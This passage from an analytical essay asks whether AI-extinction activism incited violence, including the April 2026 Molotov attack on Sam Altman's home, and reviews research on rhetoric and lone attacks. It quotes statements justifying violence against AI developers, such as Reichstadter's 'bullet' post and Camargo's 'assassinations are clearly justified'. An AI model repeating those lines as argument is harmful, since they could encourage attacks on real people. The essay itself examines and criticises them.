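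Yudkowsky had conceded much of this by 31 March 2023, agreeing that a declared policy of striking non-signatories would be "extraordinary". The addendum offers one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. But the second forum reader pointed out that this strike was also unlawful, though the reader thought Israel was right to carry it out. Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that a plan that needs every country's signature is impossible, since one refusal would be enough to kill everyone.

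Suppose an alliance publishes a limit on computing power, and a small country that never signed starts building a data centre above the limit. The country ignores a year of warnings, and the alliance destroys the building with a missile. The strike passes Yudkowsky's tests because the government could have predicted and avoided it. It is still unlawful in the ordinary sense, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The UN Security Council could authorise the strike, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions. It would be more accurate to say that Yudkowsky defends force that states have announced in advance, which may or may not be legal. A night watchman at the data centre would also have much less chance than the government to predict or avoid the strike. John Alioto, the AI engineer who debated Shapira, similarly complained that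 data centres have people in them and that the article makes no exceptions for civilians or allies.

A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* raised a different objection to the distinction, arguing that states sometimes use force unpredictably and that rebels sometimes use it predictably. Parliament arguably did so when it fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king had broken. This is a fair point about political theory, but it does little to justify a lone arsonist, whose use of force is about as unpredictable as any could be.

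These objections show that the proposal is more warlike than the word "lawful" suggests, but not that it invites private violence. Every actor in the airstrike paragraph is a government, and no treaty exists for a private attacker to enforce. Alioto also argues that violent language encourages people to condone violence even when the speaker has only states in mind. That is a causal claim, which reading the article cannot settle. Alioto did not want to blame Yudkowsky or Shapira for other people's crimes.

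### Calling developers murderers

Stop AI has made the accusation of murder more persistently than any other group discussed here. According to Techdirt, it said its blockades were meant to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". In October 2024 its co-founder Sam Kirchner said on *For Humanity*, a podcast about extinction risk, that he literally wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people".

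Kirchner was at least asking for a trial, a lawful remedy even if no court would convict. Guido Reichstadter, the other co-founder, went further when promoting a blockade that month, saying of OpenAI's staff: "These people want to see you dead." He had no evidence that they wanted anyone to die, though a campaigner with a good case might accuse them of recklessness. His claim also gives a frightened listener a reason to see an attack as self-defence. Stop AI's account just as loosely called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where many of the people most worried about AI discuss the danger.

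Stop AI did have a rule against violence. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an October 2024 post by the organiser Remmelt Ellen, describes a peaceful sit-in and refuses to work with activists who have other plans. It also says the protesters expected repeated arrests and would plead necessity in court, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. But if the greater harm is the death of everyone on Earth, necessity could excuse much more than sitting in front of a gate. The rule against violence limited the argument, and Kirchner allegedly renounced that rule before disappearing in November 2025.

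Other campaigners have used milder language. A trailer for *For Humanity* from December 2023, listed by The AI Risk Network, complained of "30-something tech dudes" who think they have permission to "toy with killing" people. The line is contemptuous and accuses them of recklessness. Andreessen has also used the word "murder", applying it to the deaths that slower AI development would fail to prevent.

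### The bullet and the burning labs

In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated the developers of human-level AI with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The sentence describes shooting developers as a "reasonable precaution", although it is conditional, doesn't call on anyone to act and doesn't identify who would shoot. Of the statements discussed here, it is the plainest example of a campaign leader excusing murder. Techdirt reproduces the post and reports no retraction, although Stop AI and PauseAI have both said that they do not permit "even joking about violence". Reichstadter's own protests, including a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, have been peaceful as far as the article describes them. This is some evidence about Reichstadter's intentions, but it doesn't make the statement more acceptable.

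John Sherman's remark is harder to judge, because people disagree about what it was. Sherman, who hosted the podcast *For Humanity*, became director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the Center said the job was to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation". The Center dismissed Sherman between May and November 2025, after a compilation of clips from the podcast circulated.

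In *dirk's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, dirk writes that Sherman said members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the danger. According to a critic in the same discussion, Sherman said that people *should* burn the labs down and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder. Sherman is predicting other people's anger in dirk's account and endorsing arson in the critic's. Even dirk's milder version has a problem, because it presents destroying the labs as the natural response of anyone who understands the facts.

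Several people in the discussion thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign, and one thought the comments perfectly reasonable given what Sherman believed was at stake. The critic replied that public speakers also reach people who are unwell and inclined to violence. The dismissal shows that a leading organisation would not keep a spokesman who talked like this, but it doesn't establish which word Sherman used. When Kirchner disappeared, Sherman publicly begged him not to "do anything violent" and warned that violence would fail miserably and have terrible consequences for the movement. Sherman also deleted the interview with Kirchner and a documentary about Stop AI.

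Ordinary supporters sometimes go further than prominent campaigners. The reader who brought up Charles I also wrote that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people with good arguments will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The reader named no target or method, and the comment was posted under an essay that argued the opposite.

### How common each kind is

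There seems to be no published count of how often campaigners make each kind of statement, but there are a few audience figures. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It reached far more people by paying established creators. One such collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Sherman's documentary about Stop AI had about 60,000 views before it was removed. So warnings in general reach many more people than Stop AI does, but these figures don't show how often anyone excuses violence.

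The quotations in circulation are a poor basis for estimating how common each kind of statement is, because critics look for the worst statements and campaigners cite their own most careful ones. A fair count would fix the list of speakers and the period in advance, collect everything they published, and have two people sort it independently. Even that would now miss some of the harshest material, which Sherman and Stop AI have deleted. The people sorting would also have to check who was speaking. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky reproduces posts by accelerationists who taunt campaigners for not resorting to violence, and a careless search could count these as campaigners' own calls for violence.

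### How both sides misquote

The accusers' usual fault is to lump different kinds of statement together. Weiss-Blatt's article in Techdirt is better than most, because it attributes its quotations, dates many of them and reports Stop AI's disavowals. But it lists Reichstadter's statement about shooting developers alongside a deleted proposal to ban AI above a certain amount of computing power, with life in prison for violators. That proposal is drastic, and Weiss-Blatt reasonably objects that dozens of existing models already exceed the limit, but it is a proposal for a law. Weiss-Blatt then concludes that "imminent doom" rhetoric, "taken together", could radicalise vulnerable people, and cites Yudkowsky as one of those who set the tone. A reader could finish the article without noticing that the statement about shooting developers came from one man in a very small group.

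Fortune (2026) spreads the blame even more widely. It reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called "some of the conversation" irresponsible, then turns to warnings about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, and then to the backlash turning violent. Lehane had not said which statements he meant, so in this context his complaint could cover a parent worried about chatbots.

Defenders more often justify the mildest statement available. Shapira described the airstrike policy as a way to deal with someone who violates an "international democratically voted on treaty". Alioto correctly objected that this was not Yudkowsky's position. The disputed sentence in TIME is about a country outside the agreement, and that policy is harder to defend than the one Shapira described.

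Yudkowsky does something similar in the 2026 essay. He answers the charge of stochastic terrorism as though it were a charge against criticising AI "at all", which is so broad that few people would defend it. He writes that the movement's leaders are begging their followers to stay peaceful, "as they've said in the past, but louder now". This was true of Yudkowsky and of PauseAI. But Reichstadter had also helped to lead a campaign against AI, and the essay discusses neither the bullet post nor Stop AI's talk of murder.

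## The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 and who was blamed

Most accusations of stochastic terrorism against AI campaigners rest on the case of Daniel Moreno-Gama. He was 20 in April 2026 and came from Spring, near Houston, Texas, where he worked part-time at a pizzeria and had attended community college. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges against him. Nearly everything the public knows about him comes from prosecutors, his lawyers, the groups whose forums he used, and those who accuse the campaigners, all of whom have a position to defend.

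### The morning of 10 April

In the federal *Criminal Complaint*, sworn three days after the attack, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, some three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

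Cameras filmed both incidents, and Villalobos believes the footage shows the same man. The defendant's lawyers have mostly argued in public about his state of mind and the severity of the charges. Diamond Ward, the public defender in the state case, called it a "property crime, at best". A trial would probably focus on what he intended and how ill he was.

In the first part of the document, titled "Your Last Warning" and bearing Moreno-Gama's name, the author wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and that if he was going to advocate killing to others, he "must lead by example". He also listed names and addresses that apparently belonged to AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter telling Altman to treat his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Federal prosecutors also say,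 in the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), that Moreno-Gama asked others to join his movement. If he wrote the document, he made the most explicit call for murder in the case.

At a bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan said the suspect had "planned for weeks" to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and buy kerosene, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports details from records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. The suspect checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in northern California, and returned the next day. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in his hotel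 room.

In June, police were still trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for the suspect. They thought she might have helped with the attack. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but whether she helped matters because stochastic terrorism is supposed to work on strangers who act alone. If she was a friend who knew of the plan, she would have been a much closer influence on him than any author.

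### The court cases and the dispute about his illness

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge concerns the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms. He first appeared in federal court on 1 May, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, and the magistrate ordered federal marshals to hold him.

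The state case has eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, with penalties ranging from 19 years to life in prison, Newsday (2026) reported when he entered his plea on 5 May. Neither case had reached trial by 8 July 2026. That day, a state judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

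Ward says that Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis during the attack. Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. His parents say that his mental health problems began recently and that he had never harmed anyone. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied in the spring that there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The bail judge, Kenneth Wine, accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

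By July, the court had heard that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets a California judge suspend a prosecution during treatment. Ward was not requesting it at that point. The diagnosis makes Jenkins's statement look too strong, though it doesn't establish that the defendant was psychotic on 10 April. Weeks of planning don't prove that he was well, either, since people with delusions can plan.

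Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for the district, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. That conclusion would be about Moreno-Gama's own purpose and would not make the people whose books he had read terrorists.

### What he read and wrote

The longest list of Moreno-Gama's posts comes from a hostile source, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* describes an Instagram feed full of charts of AI progress, one captioned "if we do nothing very soon we will die". It also reports that Moreno-Gama recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to other PauseAI users about four months before the attack. According to Tan, Moreno-Gama published a Substack essay in January 2026 that put extinction at "nearly certain"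 and included a poem imagining the deaths of AI developers' children. "We must deal with the threat first and ask questions later," he allegedly wrote. The essay may well be his, but the FBI had not confirmed this. When reporters asked on 13 April about a Substack account in his name, an FBI official said investigators still had work to do on that material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

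PauseAI has confirmed that he used its server on Discord, a chat service. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" there. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes Discord messages in which he called the course of AI development "a race to the grave". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A campaigner could use the same words to promote a petition, although they sound like a threat after the attack.

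At least some of Moreno-Gama's ideas about violence had sources other than warnings about AI. His alias refers to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans once fought a holy war against thinking machines. Clare Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" online with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. That killing had nothing to do with AI. Warnings about extinction may have given Moreno-Gama a reason to hate AI executives, but the UnitedHealthcare killing is a more obvious source for the idea of killing a chief executive.

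Several months before the attack, he also joined Stop AI's public forum. Stop AI says he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. That was the right answer for a group that professes nonviolence, but it also meant that nobody on the forum found out what he had wanted to say.

### Six roles or no role

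Tan calls Moreno-Gama a member of PauseAI and writes that he "held six community roles within PauseAI". PauseAI replies that he had no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. He joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages in that time.

Both statements can be true, because a "role" on Discord is a label that the people running a server create and that appears on a user's profile. Some roles give authority, such as the power to delete other people's messages. Others only record a user's country, language or interests, or open up certain chat rooms. On many servers, newcomers can pick half a dozen of these from a menu in a few minutes without speaking to anyone.

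Tan does not name the six roles, and PauseAI does not mention them in its statement. If one had made him a moderator or organiser, PauseAI's denial would be false, and Tan would probably have included such a damaging detail. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding", which also suggests the roles were trivial labels. A list of the roles and who assigned them would settle the matter. Until someone publishes one, "six community roles" is poor evidence that he held a position in PauseAI.

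Tan also accuses PauseAI of deleting Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack. PauseAI says that a moderator began to remove them, as happens whenever it bans a user, but that colleagues stopped this when they realised investigators might need them. Tan also says that a different user had earlier complained of violent rhetoric on the server and that moderators deleted the complaint, which would be more serious if true. PauseAI does not address this allegation in its statement, but reports that moderators warned Moreno-Gama about one ambiguous message, which it does not identify. The warning is better evidence of PauseAI's attitude to violence than its condemnation of the attack, because the moderators issued it when no reporter was watching.

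### What the accusers claimed

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, made one of the vaguest accusations, that "the doomers" had "helped incite" something. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann, quoted by thezvi, was clearer, writing that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that "It has to stop." Read literally, this is a demand that people stop making the forecast at all, however politely they express it. Jenkins, whose office was prosecuting Moreno-Gama, asked the nation to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not say whose.

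Chris Lehane's full complaint to the San Francisco Standard about irresponsible talk was milder than the extracts in circulation. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers", but also thought a few "bad actors" might have encouraged the violence. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe viewed them more favorably, noting that Lehane had accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI.

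Nirit Weiss-Blatt did identify a speaker. She told Goldman that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and others "keep insisting that human extinction is imminent", it should not surprise anyone if a follower "is driven to extreme action". She was claiming both that the rhetoric was a cause and that the campaigners could have foreseen the result. She also pointed to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which John Sherman interviews Elmore, but conceded that Elmore never advocates violence in it. The title resembles Moreno-Gama's phrase "close to midnight", but people have used a clock near midnight as an image of catastrophe since the 1940s, and Goldman's article contains no evidence that Moreno-Gama had seen the film.

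Tan makes the strongest accusation, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology with more than a billion dollars behind it and major newspapers to spread it. Millions of people have heard the forecast of extinction, and almost none have attacked anyone. The attack was predictable, if at all, only in the statistical sense that someone might do it, and "endpoint" suggests something much stronger.

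Some of Tan's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He writes that the Center for AI Safety's spokesperson, evidently Sherman, said people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". He omits Sherman's dismissal and leaves the disputed word "should" outside the quotation marks. He also notes that on the night of the attack Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, posted that Altman was "doing terrible stuff". Moreno-Gama had already been in California for several days, so the post cannot be why he went there.

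Tan has a better point about Yudkowsky's reply to a journalist who asked why he doesn't attack data centres if AI is so dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that an attack would not stop AI, and Tan complains that this restraint is "strategic, not moral". Mowshowitz calls Tan's complaint perhaps the worst argument of all. He says campaigners dwell on futility because listeners may not already know that such violence is futile, whereas nearly everyone agrees that it is immoral. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's character. But a listener who has heard only that violence doesn't work may come to believe that he has thought of an attack that would work, and then only the moral objection would still apply to him.

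Marc Andreessen's part in the dispute is less clear. Mowshowitz links to one of his posts as an example of implicitly calling for violence against AI's critics, or for jailing them over what they say, but does not quote it, and that description alone is not enough to judge Andreessen.

In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman himself complained about an "incendiary article" about him that had appeared a few days earlier, presumably a long profile in The New Yorker. Someone had told him that the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had dismissed this warning, and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted his choice of words. Mowshowitz, who accepts the apology, found the profile fair and doubts its timing mattered.

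The dates support that doubt. If Trevisan is right that the planning took weeks, it began before the article came out. Mowshowitz's own guess is that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, a powerful model Anthropic announced in the week of the attack, but the planning would have begun before that too. Either event could have hastened an existing plan, but neither is likely to have started it.

In the same week, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Dresser was criticizing a business rival in a memo about strategy and revenue, so her remark is not evidence that OpenAI's leaders blamed Anthropic for the firebombing.

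### How the campaigners and others replied

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. PauseAI called attempts to use the attack against the wider movement "opportunistic" and said that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public server.

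Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do", and PauseAI argues much the same. The Moreno-Gama case gives this argument little support, since he had access to a peaceful community for two years and still, if the charges are true, tried to kill someone. But the case doesn't refute the argument either, because he barely took part in that community, and anyone who calmed down after joining PauseAI would not appear in crime reports.

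Mowshowitz defends the campaigners, saying that people are not responsible for everyone who posts on their public server or repeats their slogans. But he wants others who share his worries about AI to stop saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves" or that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them. He objects to PauseAI presenting itself as the peaceful path in its statement on the attack, because he thinks this kind of talk could inflame people for little gain. He also calls a statement by Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter "quite bad".

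He is harsher about people who used the attack to demand silence, and about those who taunted campaigners for their restraint. One of the latter, João Camargo, wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Camargo meant this as proof that campaigners don't believe their own forecast. But a frightened reader who does believe it would find in his post an explicit argument for murder, which the careful campaigners never make.

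Platformer's columnist, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, responded to Altman's plea to "de-escalate the rhetoric" by pointing out that he and other AI chiefs had described their technology in existential terms for a decade. Altman had also called for settling disputes through democracy. The columnist agreed that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they can restrain AI companies by voting, but noted that OpenAI had tried to avoid restraint by lobbying against a California safety bill and for weaker European rules, and by backing an Illinois bill limiting its liability for serious harm. As Platformer says, none of this excuses an attack. It suggests, though, that anyone who wants fewer desperate people should care about whether lawful routes work, as well as what campaigners say.

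### Would he have attacked anyway?

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document that police found, it is good evidence that he acted because he feared AI would wipe out humanity and held particular executives responsible. The accusation that warnings about extinction caused the attack depends on what he would have done if he had never come across one, and his posts show only some of what he had read and when.

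Mowshowitz says nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric affected Moreno-Gama and how far he sought out the server because of what he already felt. This is the main difficulty in assigning blame. Someone terrified of AI would naturally join a group that campaigns against it, and he would leave much the same messages whether he was frightened before he joined or the group frightened him.

Illness complicates this. If psychosis made him violent and his reading about AI determined his target, he might have attacked somebody else without the warnings, perhaps a politician or a neighbour. In that case the warnings endangered Altman, as the accusers say, but did not increase the number of attacks. Or he may have been unwell but would have harmed nobody without a belief that seemed to require it, in which case the warnings led to an additional attack. The published facts are consistent with both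 possibilities.

The order of events helps a little in explaining the attack. He had been on PauseAI's server for about two years, but the urgent messages date from the last few months before the attack, so exposure to the warnings is not enough to explain why he acted when he did. By then his health had apparently changed, AI was improving quickly, and he had taken up a book that predicts everyone's death. His December post came before the first psychiatric appointment his lawyers mention, but people are often ill for some time before they see a doctor.

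Better evidence probably exists. His devices may show when he first searched for ways to hurt someone, and friends or family may remember whether he feared AI before he found the campaigners, or had earlier obsessions. Psychiatrists may testify about what he believed that night. But a criminal court has to decide what he did and intended, not who influenced him, and a guilty plea could end the case with most of this material still private.

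Even if it were proved that fear of AI caused the attack, that would not show whose words had frightened the attacker. AI executives, newspapers and novelists have all described machines that destroy humanity. Blaming Yudkowsky in particular requires evidence that his words made a difference, and one recommendation of a book is only limited evidence of that.

### Sam Kirchner

Accusers often cite Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who disappeared in November 2025, as an earlier warning. He allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders. Goldman reports that callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Tan quotes an internal company message about a threat of "physical harm to OpenAI employees" and says Kirchner may have bought weapons. Goldman wrote in mid-April 2026 that he was still missing, and she mentions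 no attack by him.

Kirchner is in one way better evidence for the accusers than Moreno-Gama, because nobody can dismiss him as a stranger who occasionally posted on a public server. He had organised his life around the belief that AI would kill everyone, and he had said publicly that OpenAI's executives were attempting murder. The allegations suggest that a committed campaigner can come to regard nonviolence as inadequate. But the alleged acts, an assault on a fellow campaigner and threats mostly reported second-hand, are much less serious than a firebombing.

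The people around Kirchner could see that something was wrong. Stop AI later said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 because the two founders had made "provocative statements regarding violence". PauseAI had only 34 messages to judge Moreno-Gama by. A dangerous member is easier to notice in a small group that meets in person than on a large public server.

Kirchner's history also shows a problem with expelling members. After Elmore expelled him from PauseAI, he helped to found Stop AI, which was willing to break the law. When Stop AI expelled him too, he vanished. Both groups had good reasons, and a group can't reasonably keep a man who allegedly hits colleagues. But each expulsion took him further from people who might have talked him out of violence, as PauseAI says peaceful movements do. The obvious way to limit that danger is to warn the police, as Stop AI did.

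### Two shootings from the same week

On Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. The San Francisco Standard reported that the house appeared to have been the target of a second attack. Police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, for negligent discharge of a firearm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted the house. Counting it as a second anti-AI attack would require new evidence.

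A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. Gibson's eight-year-old son was inside. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Tan lists this shooting with the firebombing and attributes both to the ideology of AI doom.

But the note does not mention extinction, and people oppose data centres for many other reasons. Residents across the country complain about electricity bills and noise, and some of them have no opinion about superintelligence. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the case in mid-April, the police had not shared details of any suspect or motive. The shooting may belong in a count of violence over AI infrastructure, but an accuser would have to find out who fired the shots and what that person believed before using it against people who warn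 of extinction.

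## What studies show about public rhetoric and lone attacks

One attacker's history can't show whether warnings about AI increase the number of attacks, because nobody can know what he would have done if he hadn't heard them. Researchers instead compare many people or places that received different amounts of the same message. Their best studies show that broadcasts can increase violence when the broadcaster tells listeners to kill and a government promises not to punish those who do. The evidence is weaker for speech that doesn't call for violence, and nobody appears to have published a study that measures the effect of AI doom rhetoric.

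### What a handful of attacks can prove

Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once a year on average, and a new kind of speech doubles the rate to two. The attributable fraction is then (2 − 1)/2, or one half. The fraction is smaller if only some people hear the speech. If a tenth of the population hears it, and those people were previously no more dangerous than anyone else, doubling their risk raises the number of attacks from 100 to 110. The attributable fraction is then 10/110, or about 9%.

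Rare events also cluster by chance. If attacks occur independently at an average of one a year, the chance of two or more in a given year is 1 − 2e^(−1), about 26%. At an average of two a year, it is 1 − 3e^(−2), about 59%. If both rates were considered equally likely beforehand, a year with at least two attacks would raise the probability of the higher rate to about 69%. But if the speech had no effect and the average stayed at one a year, about one year in four would still have two or more attacks.

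A longer record makes a change in the attack rate easier to detect, but only slowly. The table shows how many attacks an analyst would need to see before the chance of that many at the old rate fell below 5%, and how often a doubled rate would produce that many.

| Length of record | Attacks expected at the old rate | Attacks needed to make luck unlikely | Chance that a doubled rate produces that many |
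|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 5 years | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 years | 10 | 16 | 84% |

These figures understate the analyst's difficulty, because they rest on the assumptions that the old rate is known exactly and that only the speech has changed. AI also changed enormously while the warnings about it were spreading, so even a proven rise in attacks could come from lost jobs, new data centres or products that people hate rather than from the warnings.

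By the same arithmetic, the campaigners' defenders can't use a year without attacks to show that the warnings are harmless. If the true rate were two attacks a year, about one year in seven would still pass without any.

### Radio that told people to kill

The best evidence that broadcasting can cause killing comes from Rwanda in 1994, when extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM urged the extermination of the Tutsi, called them cockroaches and described violence against them as self-defence. It also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

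*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of the radio station RTLM. Hills block radio signals in a more or less random pattern, so one village might receive RTLM well while a similar village did not. The study calculated each village's reception from the terrain and the positions of the transmitters, then compared it with the number of villagers later prosecuted for genocidal violence. The authorities prosecuted about 509,000 people nationwide.

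Participation was 12–13% higher for each standard deviation of extra radio coverage (a measure of how much coverage typically varied between villages). Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 9.9% of all participation, or about 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share was 29% for the organised militias and 6.5% for people who acted outside them.

Several checks support this result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state broadcaster, had no detectable effect, so the cause was apparently what RTLM broadcast and not radio in general. A separate survey of about 2,400 households also found that mothers in places with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons. This evidence doesn't depend on prosecutions, which might be a misleading measure if radio affected who was reported to the courts.

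The estimate relies on a calculated broadcast signal, which shows who could have listened but not who did. There were also no village-level records of deaths, so Yanagizawa-Drott treats a figure of about 50,000 deaths from the broadcasts as speculative.

Critics who accuse AI campaigners could fairly cite this study as evidence that words can cause violence. But it supports the idea of stochastic terrorism less than it first appears, because most of the effect on the militias was indirect. Of the roughly 22,000 people who took part in militia violence because of RTLM, about 6,000 did so because their own village could hear it, and the other 16,000 did so because people in nearby villages could.

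Interviews help explain this. The political scientist Scott Straus surveyed more than 200 perpetrators, most of whom said that radio was not their main reason for taking part. The broadcasts won over some local hard-liners, who then recruited other men in person. According to Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, Straus argues that the radio messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. In the standard account of stochastic terrorism, by contrast, a broadcast prompts a stranger to act alone.

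### Speakers who did not order an attack

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a weekly radio audience of about 30 million Americans in the 1930s, is closer to the kind of speaker the theory describes. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, also relied on chance differences in radio reception, comparing otherwise similar counties with stronger and weaker signals. Coughlin had turned against President Franklin Roosevelt by the 1936 election, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to his broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 2.4 percentage points.

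Coughlin appears to have been unusually persuasive. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said that Coughlin had persuaded about 28% of listeners to vote against Roosevelt, and that earlier research had found a persuasion rate of about 11% for Fox News.

Coughlin became more openly antisemitic in the late 1930s. Cities with one standard deviation more exposure to his broadcasts in those years were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Exposure to the earlier, milder broadcasts had no such effect, which is good evidence that the content made the difference. The study shows that a single broadcaster can change what large numbers of people believe and whom they associate with. But Wang measured votes and local branches, not violence, so the study doesn't show whether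 any listeners became violent as a result.

Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, examined whether hostility to refugees on Facebook led to crimes against them in Germany. Their sample covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to a summary from the Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime-prevention congress. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, crimes against refugees rose more in municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones with lighter use.

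To test whether some outside event, such as a crime committed by a refugee, might have provoked both the posts and the attacks, Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet connection failed. Residents still knew about the outside event but couldn't see the posts, and the link between posts and attacks weakened. It also weakened when other big stories distracted people. Posts about subjects other than refugees did not predict attacks.

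This is probably the best evidence for the causal claim that accusers usually make, because most of the people posting did not know the attackers. But such a finding requires a lot of data. Refugees in Germany suffered between four and five attacks a day in this period. If AI companies had suffered four or five attacks in two years, the same method would have detected no effect.

### How a large county can look like a dangerous speech

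A dispute over Donald Trump's 2016 campaign shows what can go wrong when researchers lack a natural experiment like the one the Rwandan hills provided. Martinez-Ebers, Branton and Feinberg (2019), in *Counties that hosted a 2016 Trump rally saw a 226 percent increase*, presented what they called suggestive evidence that Trump's rhetoric had consequences. Politicians and national news outlets repeated the number. As PolitiFact explained, it came from comparing counties that had hosted a rally with similar counties that had not, but many readers took it to mean that hate crimes more than tripled in a county after Trump spoke there.

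Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, then doctoral students at Harvard, replied in Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent*. Candidates tend to hold rallies in populous counties, which have more incidents of every kind. Suppose a county of a million people and a county of 100,000 each record five hate incidents a year per 100,000 residents. The large county will have 50 incidents and the small one five. If Trump visits only the large one, an analyst who ignores population will find ten times as many incidents in the rally county, although residents of both counties face the same risk.

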